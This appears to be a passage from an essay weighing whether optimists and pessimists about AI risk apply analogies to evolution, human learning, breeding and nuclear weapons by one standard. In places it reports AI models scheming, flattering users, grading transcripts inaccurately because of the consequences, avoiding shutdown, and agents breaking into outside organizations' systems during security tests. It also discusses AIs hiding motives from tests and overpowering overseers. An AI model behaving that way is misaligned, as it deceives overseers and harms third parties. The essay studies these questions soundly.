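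The argument is weaker as support for the claim that AI will turn out well, because inborn drives may explain much of the human success that it starts from. Pope's rule about mechanisms would require him to show that AI training has a good substitute for those drives. Belrose and Pope name one, the developers' control over rewards, so they have not clearly applied a double standard. But that substitute needs much more support before it could justify an estimate as low as 1 percent. Greenblatt raised a related doubt about the claim that each generation of AI can control the next. Developers might keep one generation harmless while it works for them, but still face hidden hostility from its successors once the successors' work becomes too hard for humans to check.

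### Moneylending, cookies and Microsoft

Barnett and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from human learning than Pope did in 2022. They say the similarities between evolution and gradient descent "basically stop there". They compare evolution to training a program that itself trains a neural network. The network may develop quirks that nobody could have predicted from the program's objective, but those quirks are weak evidence of what happens when developers train a network directly.

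That reason is sound, although other people have found more similarities than the essay allows. A species that adapts to one habitat may do badly elsewhere, much as a model can fit its training examples too closely and fail on new ones. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic tend to lose out to ordinary bacteria when the drug is absent. Similarly, models trained to resist deliberate attacks tend to perform worse overall. One critic of the evolution analogy replied that anyone can find such parallels after the fact, and that brains have inspired features of neural networks while evolution, as far as the critic knew, has inspired none. This reply supports the preference for human learning but doesn't refute the other similarities.

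Instead of evolution, Barnett and colleagues use the example of a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral. A child who grows up there will almost certainly come to agree. They infer that what people are trained on strongly predicts what they will do and care about, and conclude: "You do get what you train for."

Stated as a general rule, the critics' objection to the evolution analogy is that a comparison fails if the process that is supposed to shape behavior acts on it only indirectly. The child's learning passes this test because it changes the connections in the child's brain. The culture does not quite pass, because parents and teachers can only arrange experiences from which the child's brain then learns. Belrose and Pope stressed this limitation, but it helps the argument, because if indirect teaching can make a belief so predictable, direct training might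 do even better. Preferring this example to evolution is therefore justified, so long as the conclusion is that training can produce predictable values.

The essay's conclusion is broader than that. Someone may sincerely believe that charging interest is wrong and still do it when short of money, so a predictable belief does not ensure predictable conduct. The example also involves a rule everyone agrees on, and it doesn't show how often children reject what their parents teach them. In his 2024 essay, Barnett warned against choosing examples this way and asked for equal rigor. The 2025 essay, which he wrote with two others, names no difference between human learning and gradient descent. That omission falls short of the standard he set, but it is only weak evidence of a double standard because the essay does not reject those differences when opponents raise them.

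Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its developers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could say the same about anyone. A coworker could have many motives for bringing cookies to the office, including a plan to poison everybody, but they say we are right to ignore that possibility unless we have specific evidence for it.

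The coworker comparison works as a reply to the bare claim that many motives fit the same behavior, since it would be unreasonable to treat every possible motive as equally likely, for a coworker or an AI. But we trust the coworker because of what we know about people. Poisoners are rare, most people have inborn feelings for others, and a poisoner would probably go to prison. Nobody rewarded the coworker thousands of times for seeming generous, and rewards of that kind are what made Yudkowsky and Soares suspicious. The comparison therefore cannot show that a chatbot's friendliness is as good a sign of its motives as a person's is.

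Barnett and colleagues have separate evidence for trusting AI. Millions of people use these models every day, often in situations their training did not cover, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. The two sides disagree about what the known cases of misbehavior show, but this evidence comes from AI itself and does not depend on the comparison with coworkers. Preferring the cookie analogy to the evolution analogy is justified if the cookie analogy is only meant to illustrate a mistake in reasoning. But if it is meant to show that AI is probably benign, it fails the essay's own requirement that the same process shape the motives of both things being compared.

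Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish sharply between the time before an AI can defeat humanity and the time after. Barnett and colleagues reply that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but cannot take over the world, and that AIs will also pass through such a middle stage. One real example is enough here, because the claim is only that a middle stage exists. Because Microsoft is real, the comparison also avoids their objection to dragons.

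They then say that people will be able to notice and correct problems during this stage. The Microsoft example supports that claim less well. Microsoft's employees can refuse orders or talk to reporters, courts can demand its documents, and all its decisions depend on people. An equally powerful AI might have no insiders who could expose it. The conclusion depends on people discovering faults, so a company whose workers can reveal them is an unusually favorable example.

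The critics' preference for enhanced humans over dragons remains the hardest part of their argument to defend. They dismiss the dragons as nonexistent and fault Yudkowsky and Soares for theorizing about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings", but that description fits the enhanced humans nearly as well.

Critics can reasonably claim that the enhanced humans would pass through intermediate stages, because human biology is real. They have less basis for claiming that these people would reveal their faults in time, because nobody has seen such people and ordinary humans sometimes hide their intentions for years. Society would also have decades to respond between human generations, and may have much less time between versions of an AI. If the dragons can be dismissed just because they don't exist, it is a double standard to rely on the enhanced humans to argue that faults would show in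 time.

The double standard is small, however, because the critics could drop the complaint about nonexistence and rely on their better argument, that language models have become more controllable. Yudkowsky and Soares would still deny that success with weaker models predicts success with a superintelligence, but that dispute is about AI itself, so comparisons with dragons or enhanced humans can't resolve it.

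### Byrnes and the designer on the savannah

Preferring the human learning analogy to the evolution analogy does not make someone an optimist. Byrnes has said that he does not find the evolution analogy useful for predicting that AIs will care about strange by-products of their training. He still considers that outcome plausible, and he uses a story about human learning to explain why.

Imagine that a demigod called Ev designed humans on the African savannah 100,000 years ago, intending them to spread their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and chooses what they will find rewarding. She makes injury painful so that they will avoid it, and sweetness pleasant so that they will eat sugary food. After some testing and adjustment, she leaves them alone. Their descendants invent ice cream and video games, follow fashions and superstitions, and take drugs to suppress the hunger she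 gave them. Each of her choices was sensible, but she could hardly have foreseen the results in detail.

In this story, Ev stands for AI developers, human learning for AI training, and adult humans for the finished AIs. Pope's complaint that natural selection worked blindly on genes doesn't apply, because Ev chooses the rewards deliberately. The complaint that nobody can learn from imaginary beings also doesn't apply, because although Ev is imaginary, ice cream and appetite suppressants are real. Byrnes uses the story to argue that developers may not be able to predict what an AI will want, even if they design its rewards carefully.

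The story does depend on Ev's long absence. Pope's list of the mistakes that made the human case peculiar includes letting a learner run without supervision, and he thinks no sane developer would repeat them. Byrnes expects people will eventually let AIs act on their own and invent new technology without detailed human approval, whether or not this is wise. He also expects future AIs to keep learning as they work, as people do, because employers will want them to handle unfamiliar combinations of tasks. Current language models generally do not change their parameters while solving a problem.

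If an AI keeps learning, tests of its earlier behavior may become unreliable. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, thought Byrnes exaggerated this problem, since reading the morning newspaper does not turn someone into a different person. Byrnes agreed about the newspaper, but said a better comparison would be how someone's values change over years. Belrose answered that developers could let an AI keep learning in various test environments and watch what happens. This might reveal gradual changes if the tests last long enough and resemble the situations the AI will later face.

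In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes uses an inborn drive he calls Approval Reward to explain why ordinary human behavior looks so reassuring, and warns that future AIs may lack this drive. But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he treats such drives as a possible starting point for making AI safe. If developers could build them into an AI, that would remove one of the main differences that weaken the human learning analogy, though he says that nobody yet knows what code would do this.

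Byrnes would still be pessimistic if the technical problem had an easy solution. He thinks some people would fail to use it, or would deliberately build AIs with strong aims of their own, to make money, win a war or see what happens. His pessimism rests partly on predictions about how people will behave, which neither the evolution analogy nor the human learning analogy covers.

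## Do defenders of the evolution analogy test its rivals as strictly?

Human learning is one rival to the evolution analogy. Some critics instead compare AI training with selective breeding, in which people choose which animals reproduce. Defenders of the evolution analogy have good replies, but several of them also limit what evolution can show about AI.

### What the book takes from evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares use the evolution analogy in the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For". One of their examples is sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies people's inherited taste for sweet food but provides almost no energy. They infer that the link between an AI's training and its eventual desires would be complicated, and that engineers could not predict it.

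This alone doesn't imply that everyone dies, because developers might find and fix the unwanted results. The book therefore adds that some of these complications are hard to see and others are hard to patch. Some would appear only after an AI had learned and deliberated for a long time, revised its own goals, or built new AIs. The authors write that if all the complications showed up early and had easy solutions, they would be saying only that everyone dies if "any fool" builds it.

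Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, gives an example of a late complication. A future AI might have to decide how to treat someone whose mind runs on a computer and has edited itself until it wants nothing but accounting work. Almost nothing in the AI's training would have prepared it for that decision, and early humans were equally unprepared for condoms.

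The book's online material also makes an argument that does not mention evolution. Someone trains an AI to paint a barn red, and the AI ends up liking smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors. Any of these desires would get the barn painted, but they would lead a much more capable AI to do very different things. Harms points out that a critic quoted this passage but answered it by listing differences between evolution and AI training, which does not address the barn argument. The barn example shows that several motives can fit the same behavior, but because it is imaginary, it can't show how often training produces a bad one.

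The book suggests that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. Evolution is a real case, but it produced human intelligence only once, so it cannot show what a second attempt would have produced. One critic of the book replied that separate training runs of neural networks often have much in common. On this point, evidence from AI is more useful than the analogy.

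### Breeding for friendliness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called natural selection a relatively weak analogy because people can deliberately shape AI training. He thought breeding was a better one. If someone bred humans to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction), he would expect them to stay that way across the current range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding program carefully, he thought it might break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities. He called this conclusion tentative.

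Nobody has bred humans this way, so the actual evidence comes from animals. Another critic of the book points out that dogs have developed stronger hormonal responses to human faces and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves. The breeds that attack people unprompted were mostly bred for aggression. But this critic also says that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace humanity with owners it liked better. This treats the two analogies evenly, because the critic considers what dogs would want if they had far more options, as the book does for humans.

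One reader reported finding no answer to Christiano in the book's online resources for the fourth chapter. The lack of an answer there wouldn't show a double standard. The authors may have thought they had answered his point elsewhere, and Yudkowsky had called the essay containing it a solid contribution overall. In an older post, *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, Yudkowsky had also warned against harnessing evolution, citing bacteria that evolved resistance to antibiotics within a few decades. But nobody was breeding those bacteria to resist antibiotics. They show that selection can defeat people who are fighting it, which is weak evidence about what happens when people direct selection.

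A MIRI staff member answered the breeding comparison, while stressing that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had seen the answer. Tigers look bright orange to us, but their prey can hardly tell orange from green, so selection made tigers hard for prey to see in green foliage and did nothing about how they look to us. The staff member argued that developers can likewise shape an AI only along the dimensions they know to measure, and that it may be very strange along the others.

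The staff member admitted that natural selection, not a breeder, colored the tiger. This matters because Christiano's point was that breeders, unlike natural selection, can look at an animal, notice something they dislike and change what they select for. Pugs and bulldogs, which the staff member mentions later, are a better example because people bred them deliberately and still could not get the look they wanted without breathing problems. But the breeders could hear those problems and carried on, so the example shows more clearly that breeders accept bad side effects than that they miss them.

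The same answer points out that breeding starts from a familiar animal, whose traits vary within known limits, while an AI can turn out in many more ways. As a general rule, this would exclude any comparison whose source case started from a more constrained design than AI does. It would exclude evolution too, since human brains came from small changes to the brains of earlier primates. But the difference need not weaken the evolution analogy, because if even a constrained process gave humans desires that do not track gene-spreading, a less constrained one might do worse. It is therefore fair to use the difference against breeding only, since it can weaken a reassuring comparison while strengthening an alarming one.

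This defense works only if AI training is less constrained than breeding, and critics deny that. Developers can give a model billions of examples of the output they want, but nobody could breed a dog to speak fluent English. If training constrains the result more than breeding does, the difference favors the critics in both comparisons. Evidence about dogs or humans can't settle this, because the dispute is about how AI training works.

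### The jump in power

Another defender of the book argued that the breeding analogy leaves out the most dangerous step, when a mind gains options it didn't have while its desires were forming. Humans acquired their desires as hunter-gatherers, who had few ways to change their surroundings, and then built a civilization that gave them far more. Many of the new options satisfied the old desires without spreading genes. An AI might likewise go from answering questions as a chatbot to being able to seize power. A family dog never gets that option, so its good behavior does not show what it would do with such power.

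This is a strong objection to drawing confidence from the dog analogy. But a comparison of the three cases shows that evolution also lacks part of what the argument needs.

| | Evolution of humans | Breeding of dogs | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone chooses what to favor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone checks the results and makes corrections | No | Yes | Yes |
| The creature later gains far more options | Yes | No | Expected |
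| The creature becomes able to defeat whoever shaped it | Nobody to defeat | No | Feared |

Evolution includes a jump to new options, and it shows that desires which worked well under earlier conditions can then have unexpected results. But it includes no overseer. It does not show whether careful overseers would have noticed the problem beforehand, because natural selection cannot look ahead. Nor does it show what a creature does when it can overpower overseers who have been correcting it. Defenders who dismiss breeding because it contains no such takeover must admit that evolution contains none either. They treat the two comparisons fairly if they use evolution only to show that new options can change the results of old desires.

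Some critics also doubt that the human jump changed people's aims as much as the book suggests. People limited family size by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception, and foragers have tended to have fewer children than farmers, for whom children are an economic asset. On this account, evolution gave people several desires to weigh against one another, and contraception only made it easier to act on them. If so, contraception is a less dramatic example, though it is still true that few people care about spreading their genes as such.

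The defender who raised the jump also argued that developers cannot test for it. They could give an AI power a little at a time, but that is like testing a possibly rebellious general by giving him one battalion. They could also stage a fake opportunity to take over, but a clever AI might recognize it as fake. If this argument is right, it limits the evidence from every comparison and gives no reason to prefer evolution.

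### Hens, insects and cows

Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) is a dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia. Doomimir offers human evolution as empirical evidence that AI will go wrong. He admits that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but says the differences are not relevant to the lessons he draws. Simplicia replies that even selective breeding basically works, since people have produced loyal dogs and meaty livestock. Doomimir then lists failures of selective breeding. Selecting insects for small populations led them to eat larvae instead of having fewer young, and selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbors less productive.

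Doomimir accepts breeding as evidence about AI training and disputes what it shows. He never says it is too different to count, though he can seem to excuse evolution's differences while holding breeding's failures against it. He points out that a hen can outlay her neighbors by bullying them, so a breeder who counts only each hen's eggs will reward the bully, and that a developer's score can have the same fault.

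Doomimir can fairly cite the hens against the claim that selection always produces what the selector wanted, because one failure refutes it. Simplicia agrees that the claim would be "a really dumb idea". However, Doomimir also predicts that a superintelligence's goals will bear no resemblance to what its makers trained it for. A forecast that strong has to account for breeding's successes, such as the dogs, as well as its failures. Doomimir applies a double standard when he counts the failures as evidence about AI and gives the successes no weight.

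Simplicia finds a subtler inconsistency in how people describe selective breeding and natural selection. We say that a farmer breeds cows for milk, not for fitness, even though the cows the farmer selects leave more descendants than the others. If we described natural selection in the same way, we would say that it favored people who mated, hunted, made allies and avoided disease. People still want many of those things, so evolution begins to look like another case of getting what you select for.

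A defender could reply that AI developers want an AI to act well in situations nobody foresaw, not just to show a list of specific behaviors, and that this aim is at least as abstract as fitness. This is a reasonable ground for describing evolution's target abstractly, but then the target of breeding needs an abstract description too. The defender would have to ask whether dogs serve their owners' wider interests rather than whether they are tame, and the answer would probably be more mixed.

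Simplicia does not test her own comparison of training to dog breeding very hard. She complains that evolution is "just not the same thing as ML [machine learning] training", but breeding isn't the same thing either. She also expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty would stay roughly loyal after they became smarter than people, which nobody has observed. Her best defense is that she treats breeding as a crude version of training, so if breeding works fairly well, training should work better because it is more precise. Pessimists use the same reasoning in reverse when they argue that a less constrained process should do worse. Both arguments depend on how much control training really gives.

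Davis wrote both parts, so Doomimir's double standard is not evidence that any real pessimist has one. Harms, a real pessimist, is more careful. He responds to five differences between evolution and reinforcement learning that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog listed. He agrees that having an intelligent designer who can anticipate problems and adapt is an important difference and offers some hope, but he adds that companies do not seem to be using this advantage well.

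The blogger claimed that reinforcement learning makes AIs behave as intended during training more reliably than evolution makes animals maximize their fitness. Harms called the comparison unfair because animals live in a much messier world than most AIs train in. But the same difference separates humans from AIs in the evolution analogy, so it might also explain why humans turned out as they did. Harms can justify raising it only against the blogger's comparison, because AIs will eventually have to act in the messy world. Good behavior in a simple setting therefore gives little reassurance, while bad results in a messy one are a relevant warning. However, this defense relies on a prediction about how far good behavior will carry over.

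### How precise must a critic be?

The philosopher Will MacAskill thought the evolution analogy was fine for giving newcomers the gist of AI training, or for showing that training does not automatically give you what you want in unfamiliar situations. He thought it was bad for conveying how hard alignment is. His most basic objection was that evolution was not trying to make creatures that would maximize their fitness in new environments, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent. He also listed several things that developers can do and evolution could not:

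- watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to trip it up
- shape an individual mind in detail during training
- look inside the model, at least to a limited extent
- train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution strongly rewarded

A defender of the book replied that MacAskill had missed the analogy's purpose. On this reading, the book uses evolution only to show that a single training run can affect an AI's preferences in complicated ways. By a single run, the defender meant gradient descent on a set of examples, before anyone examines the result and makes changes. MacAskill's list mostly concerned the whole process of developing an AI, in which people inspect the model and try again. The book's case that this process will fail rests on its other premises, about complications that are hard to see, hard to patch or late to appear. The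 defender said MacAskill had ignored the hardest of these, although the conclusion depends on them.

A commenter replied that the book itself never carefully distinguishes a single run from the whole process. The commenter said this might be acceptable in a popular book, but the book would also fail such scrutiny, so the complaint was "somewhat of an isolated demand for rigor".

The defender was right that a critic should first establish what an analogy is supposed to show, and the test for a double standard begins there too. MacAskill's summary went straight from the evolution analogy to the conclusion that a superintelligence's goals would be unpredictable and misaligned, leaving out the premises that connect them. But the defender also faulted him for ignoring the distinction between single runs and the whole process, which the book does not draw and most readers would not have drawn either.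 If every argument had to draw that distinction, the book would not meet that requirement.

Still, the defender dropped the double standard, though only after someone objected. The defender agreed that hostile nitpicking could make the book look equally bad, and changed the complaint's title after another reader called it too aggressive. The defender also could not recall the book saying what happens when developers check a model partway through training and adjust it, but thought this omission did not matter much for a general audience, because readers who accept that flaws are hard to detect and fix can work out the rest.

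Another participant suggested a more forgiving standard for both sides. Neither the book nor its critics offer proofs, so a critic can fairly say that an argument rests mainly on one point and that the point is too weak, even if the book contains answers the critic finds unconvincing. By that standard, MacAskill's summary is incomplete but not a serious misrepresentation.

MacAskill said that the differences between evolution and AI development "systematically point against reasons for pessimism", and every difference he listed does. But some differences point the other way. Natural selection never involved a creature that could recognize a test and behave better during it, and its failures put no overseer in danger. His list leaves out such differences, so it cannot show that the differences weigh against pessimism on the whole, though he may have good grounds for thinking so. He has also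 said that the risk of an AI takeover is enormously important.

### Friendly models and misbehaving models

Both sides sometimes cite the behavior of real AI models, which should count for more than analogies to hens or hunter-gatherers. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust friendliness that developers trained into a chatbot, and they call language models noisy evidence because the models learned to imitate humans from the internet. Yet they also cite six kinds of misbehavior as support for their view, including scheming by Anthropic's model Claude and antisemitism from xAI's chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are recognizably human faults rather than signs of alien drives.

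It can be reasonable to learn more from bad behavior than from good. An interviewer learns little from a job applicant's politeness, because nearly all applicants are polite at interviews, but learns a good deal if the applicant insults the receptionist. Suppose a well-meaning AI would behave well in 99 percent of tests and a badly motivated one in 95 percent, because training has made both polite. Someone who starts by thinking the two equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance of bad motives from 50 percent to about 49 percent after one good result. After one lapse, the estimate should rise to about 83 percent, because the badly motivated AI lapses five times as often.

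Good behavior must still count as some evidence of good motives. In this example, a hundred good results in a row would bring the chance of bad motives below 2 percent if the tests were independent. Pessimists can reply that they are not, because a badly motivated AI might behave well in all of them while it is weak. But an AI that hid its motives perfectly would never lapse, so pessimists who assume perfect hiding can't treat lapses as evidence of bad motives. If they think instead that today's models are too clumsy to hide bad motives, they can treat lapses as warnings, but then they must also find it somewhat reassuring when lapses are rare.

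Harms comes close to denying this. He thinks that existing models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm when they go wrong. He also says he would not believe that language models were aligned even if tests found no misbehavior, because human values are complex and easy to get slightly wrong. This would be a double standard if he let each lapse raise his estimate of the danger while letting no amount of good behavior lower it, but not if he means only that good results would leave him far from convinced.

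The book gives two reasons for distrusting friendly behavior, but only the first justifies treating its six kinds of misbehavior differently. The first is that companies train models to be friendly, so a model that is hostile despite this training may reveal something its friendliness concealed. The second is that models imitate humans, which applies equally to misbehavior. People on the internet scheme and write antisemitic abuse, so a model that does the same may be copying them.

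Some misbehavior even supports the critics. Harms says that OpenAI's model GPT-4o flattered its users as a direct result of training on human approval. If so, the model learned the behavior its developers rewarded. This is still a danger, because people may reward the wrong thing, but it is a poor example of an AI learning a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

Barnett and colleagues are uneven in a different way. They count ordinary helpfulness in unfamiliar situations as evidence of good motives, but for evidence of bad motives they look for plots to kill everyone, which is a far higher bar. They say that the book's theory would most naturally predict such plots. Harms disagrees, because he doesn't expect training to reward thoughts of taking over the world when those thoughts achieve nothing during training. He also thinks current models know too little about their situation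 to form a serious plan. He expects smaller signs first, such as an AI avoiding shutdown or giving itself more time to finish a task, and says that researchers have already seen them.

The fact that the misbehavior looks human also helps Barnett and colleagues less than they suggest. It counts against the claim that AIs have alien motives. But humans blackmail, cheat and seize power, and an AI with ordinary human vices could be very dangerous if it were much more capable than any human.

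Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When its author reposted the review, he added evidence against his own argument, an Anthropic report suggesting that AIs might be starting to want things. Models told that a negative grade would get a transcript's author punished graded about 74 percent of transcripts positively. When a positive grade would bring the punishment, they graded 3 percent positively. The models seem to have graded inaccurately because of the consequences for someone else. This is some evidence that they have a preference, but the preference is apparently merciful, and they could have learned it from human writing. The result weakens the skeptic's argument but doesn't show that AIs have strange or hostile aims.

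In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the computer systems of outside organizations during security tests. An agent is an AI that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Because the break-ins affected real organizations, critics cannot dismiss them as behavior in an invented scenario. They also make the good behavior of chatbots a less reliable guide to how agents will act.

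The incidents do not show where the behavior came from. The agents were taking tests of their hacking ability, so they may have pursued the assigned task without respecting its limits, much as a bullying hen maximizes the eggs that a breeder counts. Or they may have acquired some broader desire that their developers never intended. Either could explain why they attacked the wrong target, and telling the two apart would require observing the same agents when hacking brings no reward. The rate of such incidents is also unknown without a count of comparable tests that ended without a break-in.

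Each side can also find support in these events for its account of warning signs. People discovered the break-ins and responded, as Barnett and colleagues would expect while AIs are powerful but cannot yet defeat everyone. But the safeguards failed first, and the agents were still weak enough for people to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that nobody can stop, and these agents are no more direct a test of that case than a dog or a hen.

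## Which lessons from nuclear weapons does each side accept?

Comparisons with animals and evolution are mostly about what an AI would want. Comparisons with nuclear weapons are mostly about how much harm AI could do and what governments could do about it. People use them for at least four separate arguments:

- Nuclear weapons could kill a large part of humanity, and AI could kill on that scale too.
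- Rival states have agreed to limit nuclear weapons, so they could agree to limit AI.
- Nuclear powers hold back because they fear retaliation, and fear could restrain rivals in AI.
- Few countries can make the fuel for a bomb, and withholding it slows the spread of bombs. Withholding advanced computer chips could slow the spread of dangerous AI.

Barnett's list of comparisons includes Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons, but that description could refer to any of the four arguments. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She reports that critics object to such comparisons because AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies develop it, and its development is hard for outsiders to detect. Each difference weakens some of the four arguments more than others.

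| Difference | AI could kill on that scale | States can agree to limit it | Rivals can deter each other | Controlling a scarce input works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has uses throughout the economy | Little effect | Weaker: states would give up more | Weaker: a harmless project may look threatening | Weaker: controls also block harmless uses |
| People can easily copy software | Slightly stronger: more people could misuse it | Weaker: cheating is cheap once a model exists | Weaker: sabotage may miss a copy | Much weaker after a model's release |
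| Private companies lead development | Little effect | Weaker: governments must bind companies too | Weaker: threats must reach companies through governments | Little effect while few firms make the chips |
| Outsiders can see uranium plants more easily than AI work | Little effect | Weaker: states cannot easily check compliance | Much weaker: states may not know when to act | Depends on whether inspectors can track chips |
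| A bomb does not act for itself, but an AI might | Changes the argument: no human need decide to attack | Possibly stronger: no state gains from an AI that nobody controls | Weaker: threats restrain governments, not the AI | Little effect |

A technology can be widely useful, easy to copy, privately developed and hard to observe, and still be deadly. The argument about scale has a different weakness: Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do, but AI has not yet caused mass deaths, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb*.

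Hatz defends nuclear comparisons by arguing that many of them do not require close similarity. Researchers can use them to find concepts for describing how rivals behave, identify policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She adds that finding out a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That is a good reason to study the history, but if a comparison is useful whether or not the policy would work, its usefulness is not evidence that the policy would work. Anyone who recommends an AI treaty because nuclear treaties succeeded still has to address the differences in the table.

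### Does the extinction statement depend on an analogy?

In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". They were ranking AI with nuclear war, not arguing that AI could kill everyone because nuclear weapons could. Elon Musk also ranked the two when he claimed that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. Such claims need evidence about AI, and pointing out that a program is unlike a bomb does not refute them.

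Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack criticized the comparison in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). According to *Today's AI Threat*, a summary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, they think equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. They prefer to compare AI to nuclear winter, the long darkening and cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, because AI could also do harm through slow and uncertain chains of events. They point to disinformation and political polarization as early signs.

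Their objection, stated as a general rule, is that a comparison misleads if it suggests one sudden blow when the danger builds through many connected effects. Their alternative, nuclear winter, passes this test even though a sudden war would start it, so they are applying the same standard to both comparisons. But the objection fits the 2023 statement poorly, because the statement also mentions pandemics, which take months or years to spread. Their alternative isn't reassuring about the size of the danger either, since a nuclear winter might starve people far from any explosion.

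### The fear that came before the treaty

António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, has proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In 2023, Yudkowsky went much further and called for an international agreement to stop dangerous AI development. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* quotes his statement that the agreement's members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

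Yudkowsky can't fairly be accused of accepting arms control while ignoring deterrence, because the threat of an airstrike is a deterrent. The charge would be fairer against someone who cited only the treaties that worked. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have had an international organization control the raw materials for bombs and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues believe Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons followed in 1968, and Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

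If deterrence helped make the treaty possible, a pessimist who treats the treaty as a precedent but dismisses deterrence is accepting a result while ignoring one of its causes. An AI treaty would also be hard to get while one country hopes to win outright, since that country would see little reason to give up its lead.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the nuclear comparison in a milder way. It concedes that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly, but relies mainly on nuclear arms control because adding comparisons such as telecommunications standards or chemical weapons treaties would fragment a short argument. The paper treats these alternatives fairly, since it grants that they offer valuable insights and does not fault them for anything that is also true of the nuclear case. But one of its reasons for choosing the nuclear comparison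 is that AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence, which makes the analogy easier to follow but not more accurate.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a skeptic may ask why pessimists mention the danger but not this record. Advocates of an AI treaty have to claim that arms control helped, and they need the record to support that claim. To be consistent, they should also count it as some evidence that governments can manage a technology that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

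Pessimists can give a reason for discounting the absence of nuclear war as grounds for optimism about AI. Leaders of nuclear powers controlled their own weapons and feared their rivals', whereas an AI with its own aims might not be under anyone's control. This difference weakens the case for optimism but not the case for a treaty, which would bind governments, so a pessimist can justifiably reject the first and accept the second. But a pessimist would be applying a double standard by crediting treaties for the absence of nuclear war when asking for a new treaty, then crediting luck when someone cites the same record as grounds for optimism.

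### Is nuclear power a better comparison?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread and be controlled like earlier technologies, ask whether competition between countries will lead governments to neglect accidents from ordinary AI applications. They call nuclear weapons "the wrong analogy" for this question and nuclear power the right one. Countries raced to build bombs but did not race to build unsafe reactors, because people who lived near the reactors would have suffered the consequences. Their comparison excludes military AI, which they agree is a concern.

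Their objection to the weapons comparison amounts to a rule that AI, whose accidents would mostly harm the country that allowed them, should not be compared to a technology that lets a country impose its safety risks on others. Nuclear power passes this test fairly well, though not completely, since the Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe. AI accidents may not stay local either, since AI agents broke into outside organizations in 2026.

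But Narayanan and Kapoor conclude only that there is no straightforward reason to expect such a race, and they are discussing how countries adopt AI rather than how companies develop it. For that conclusion, the difference is justified. The comparison with reactors would not help them show that an AI with its own aims can be controlled, and they do not use it that way.

Some skeptics are also suspected of rejecting the weapons comparison while citing nuclear power as a warning against overregulation. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this when they write that nuclear power provoked a backlash "generally thought to have severely hobbled its potential". But their main point is that the public does not tolerate danger close to home, and they later call the choice between regulation and wide adoption a false tradeoff.

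A critic could consistently use nuclear power as a warning, because a reactor, like most AI applications, is a civilian product that strict rules might keep from people who would benefit. The critic would be applying a double standard, however, if they had rejected the weapons comparison because AI is software that anyone can copy, since a reactor, like a nuclear weapon, can't be copied that way. Pessimists can also draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors.

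Narayanan and Kapoor also reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that governments can easily afford to train them, and that costs keep falling. They add that if everyone depends on a few models, one flaw can affect everyone, as when computer worms spread among machines running Microsoft Windows.

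Klyman and Piliero partly disagree. They point out that both a bomb and an advanced AI model require a scarce physical input, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. These views conflict less than they seem to, because withholding chips might delay the most advanced models but would do little about models that people can already download.

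Klyman and Piliero accept another nuclear lesson, that rivals should talk and share safety technology. They cite permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon. But Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding, who found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Advice on securing an AI model could raise the same problem if it revealed how the model works.

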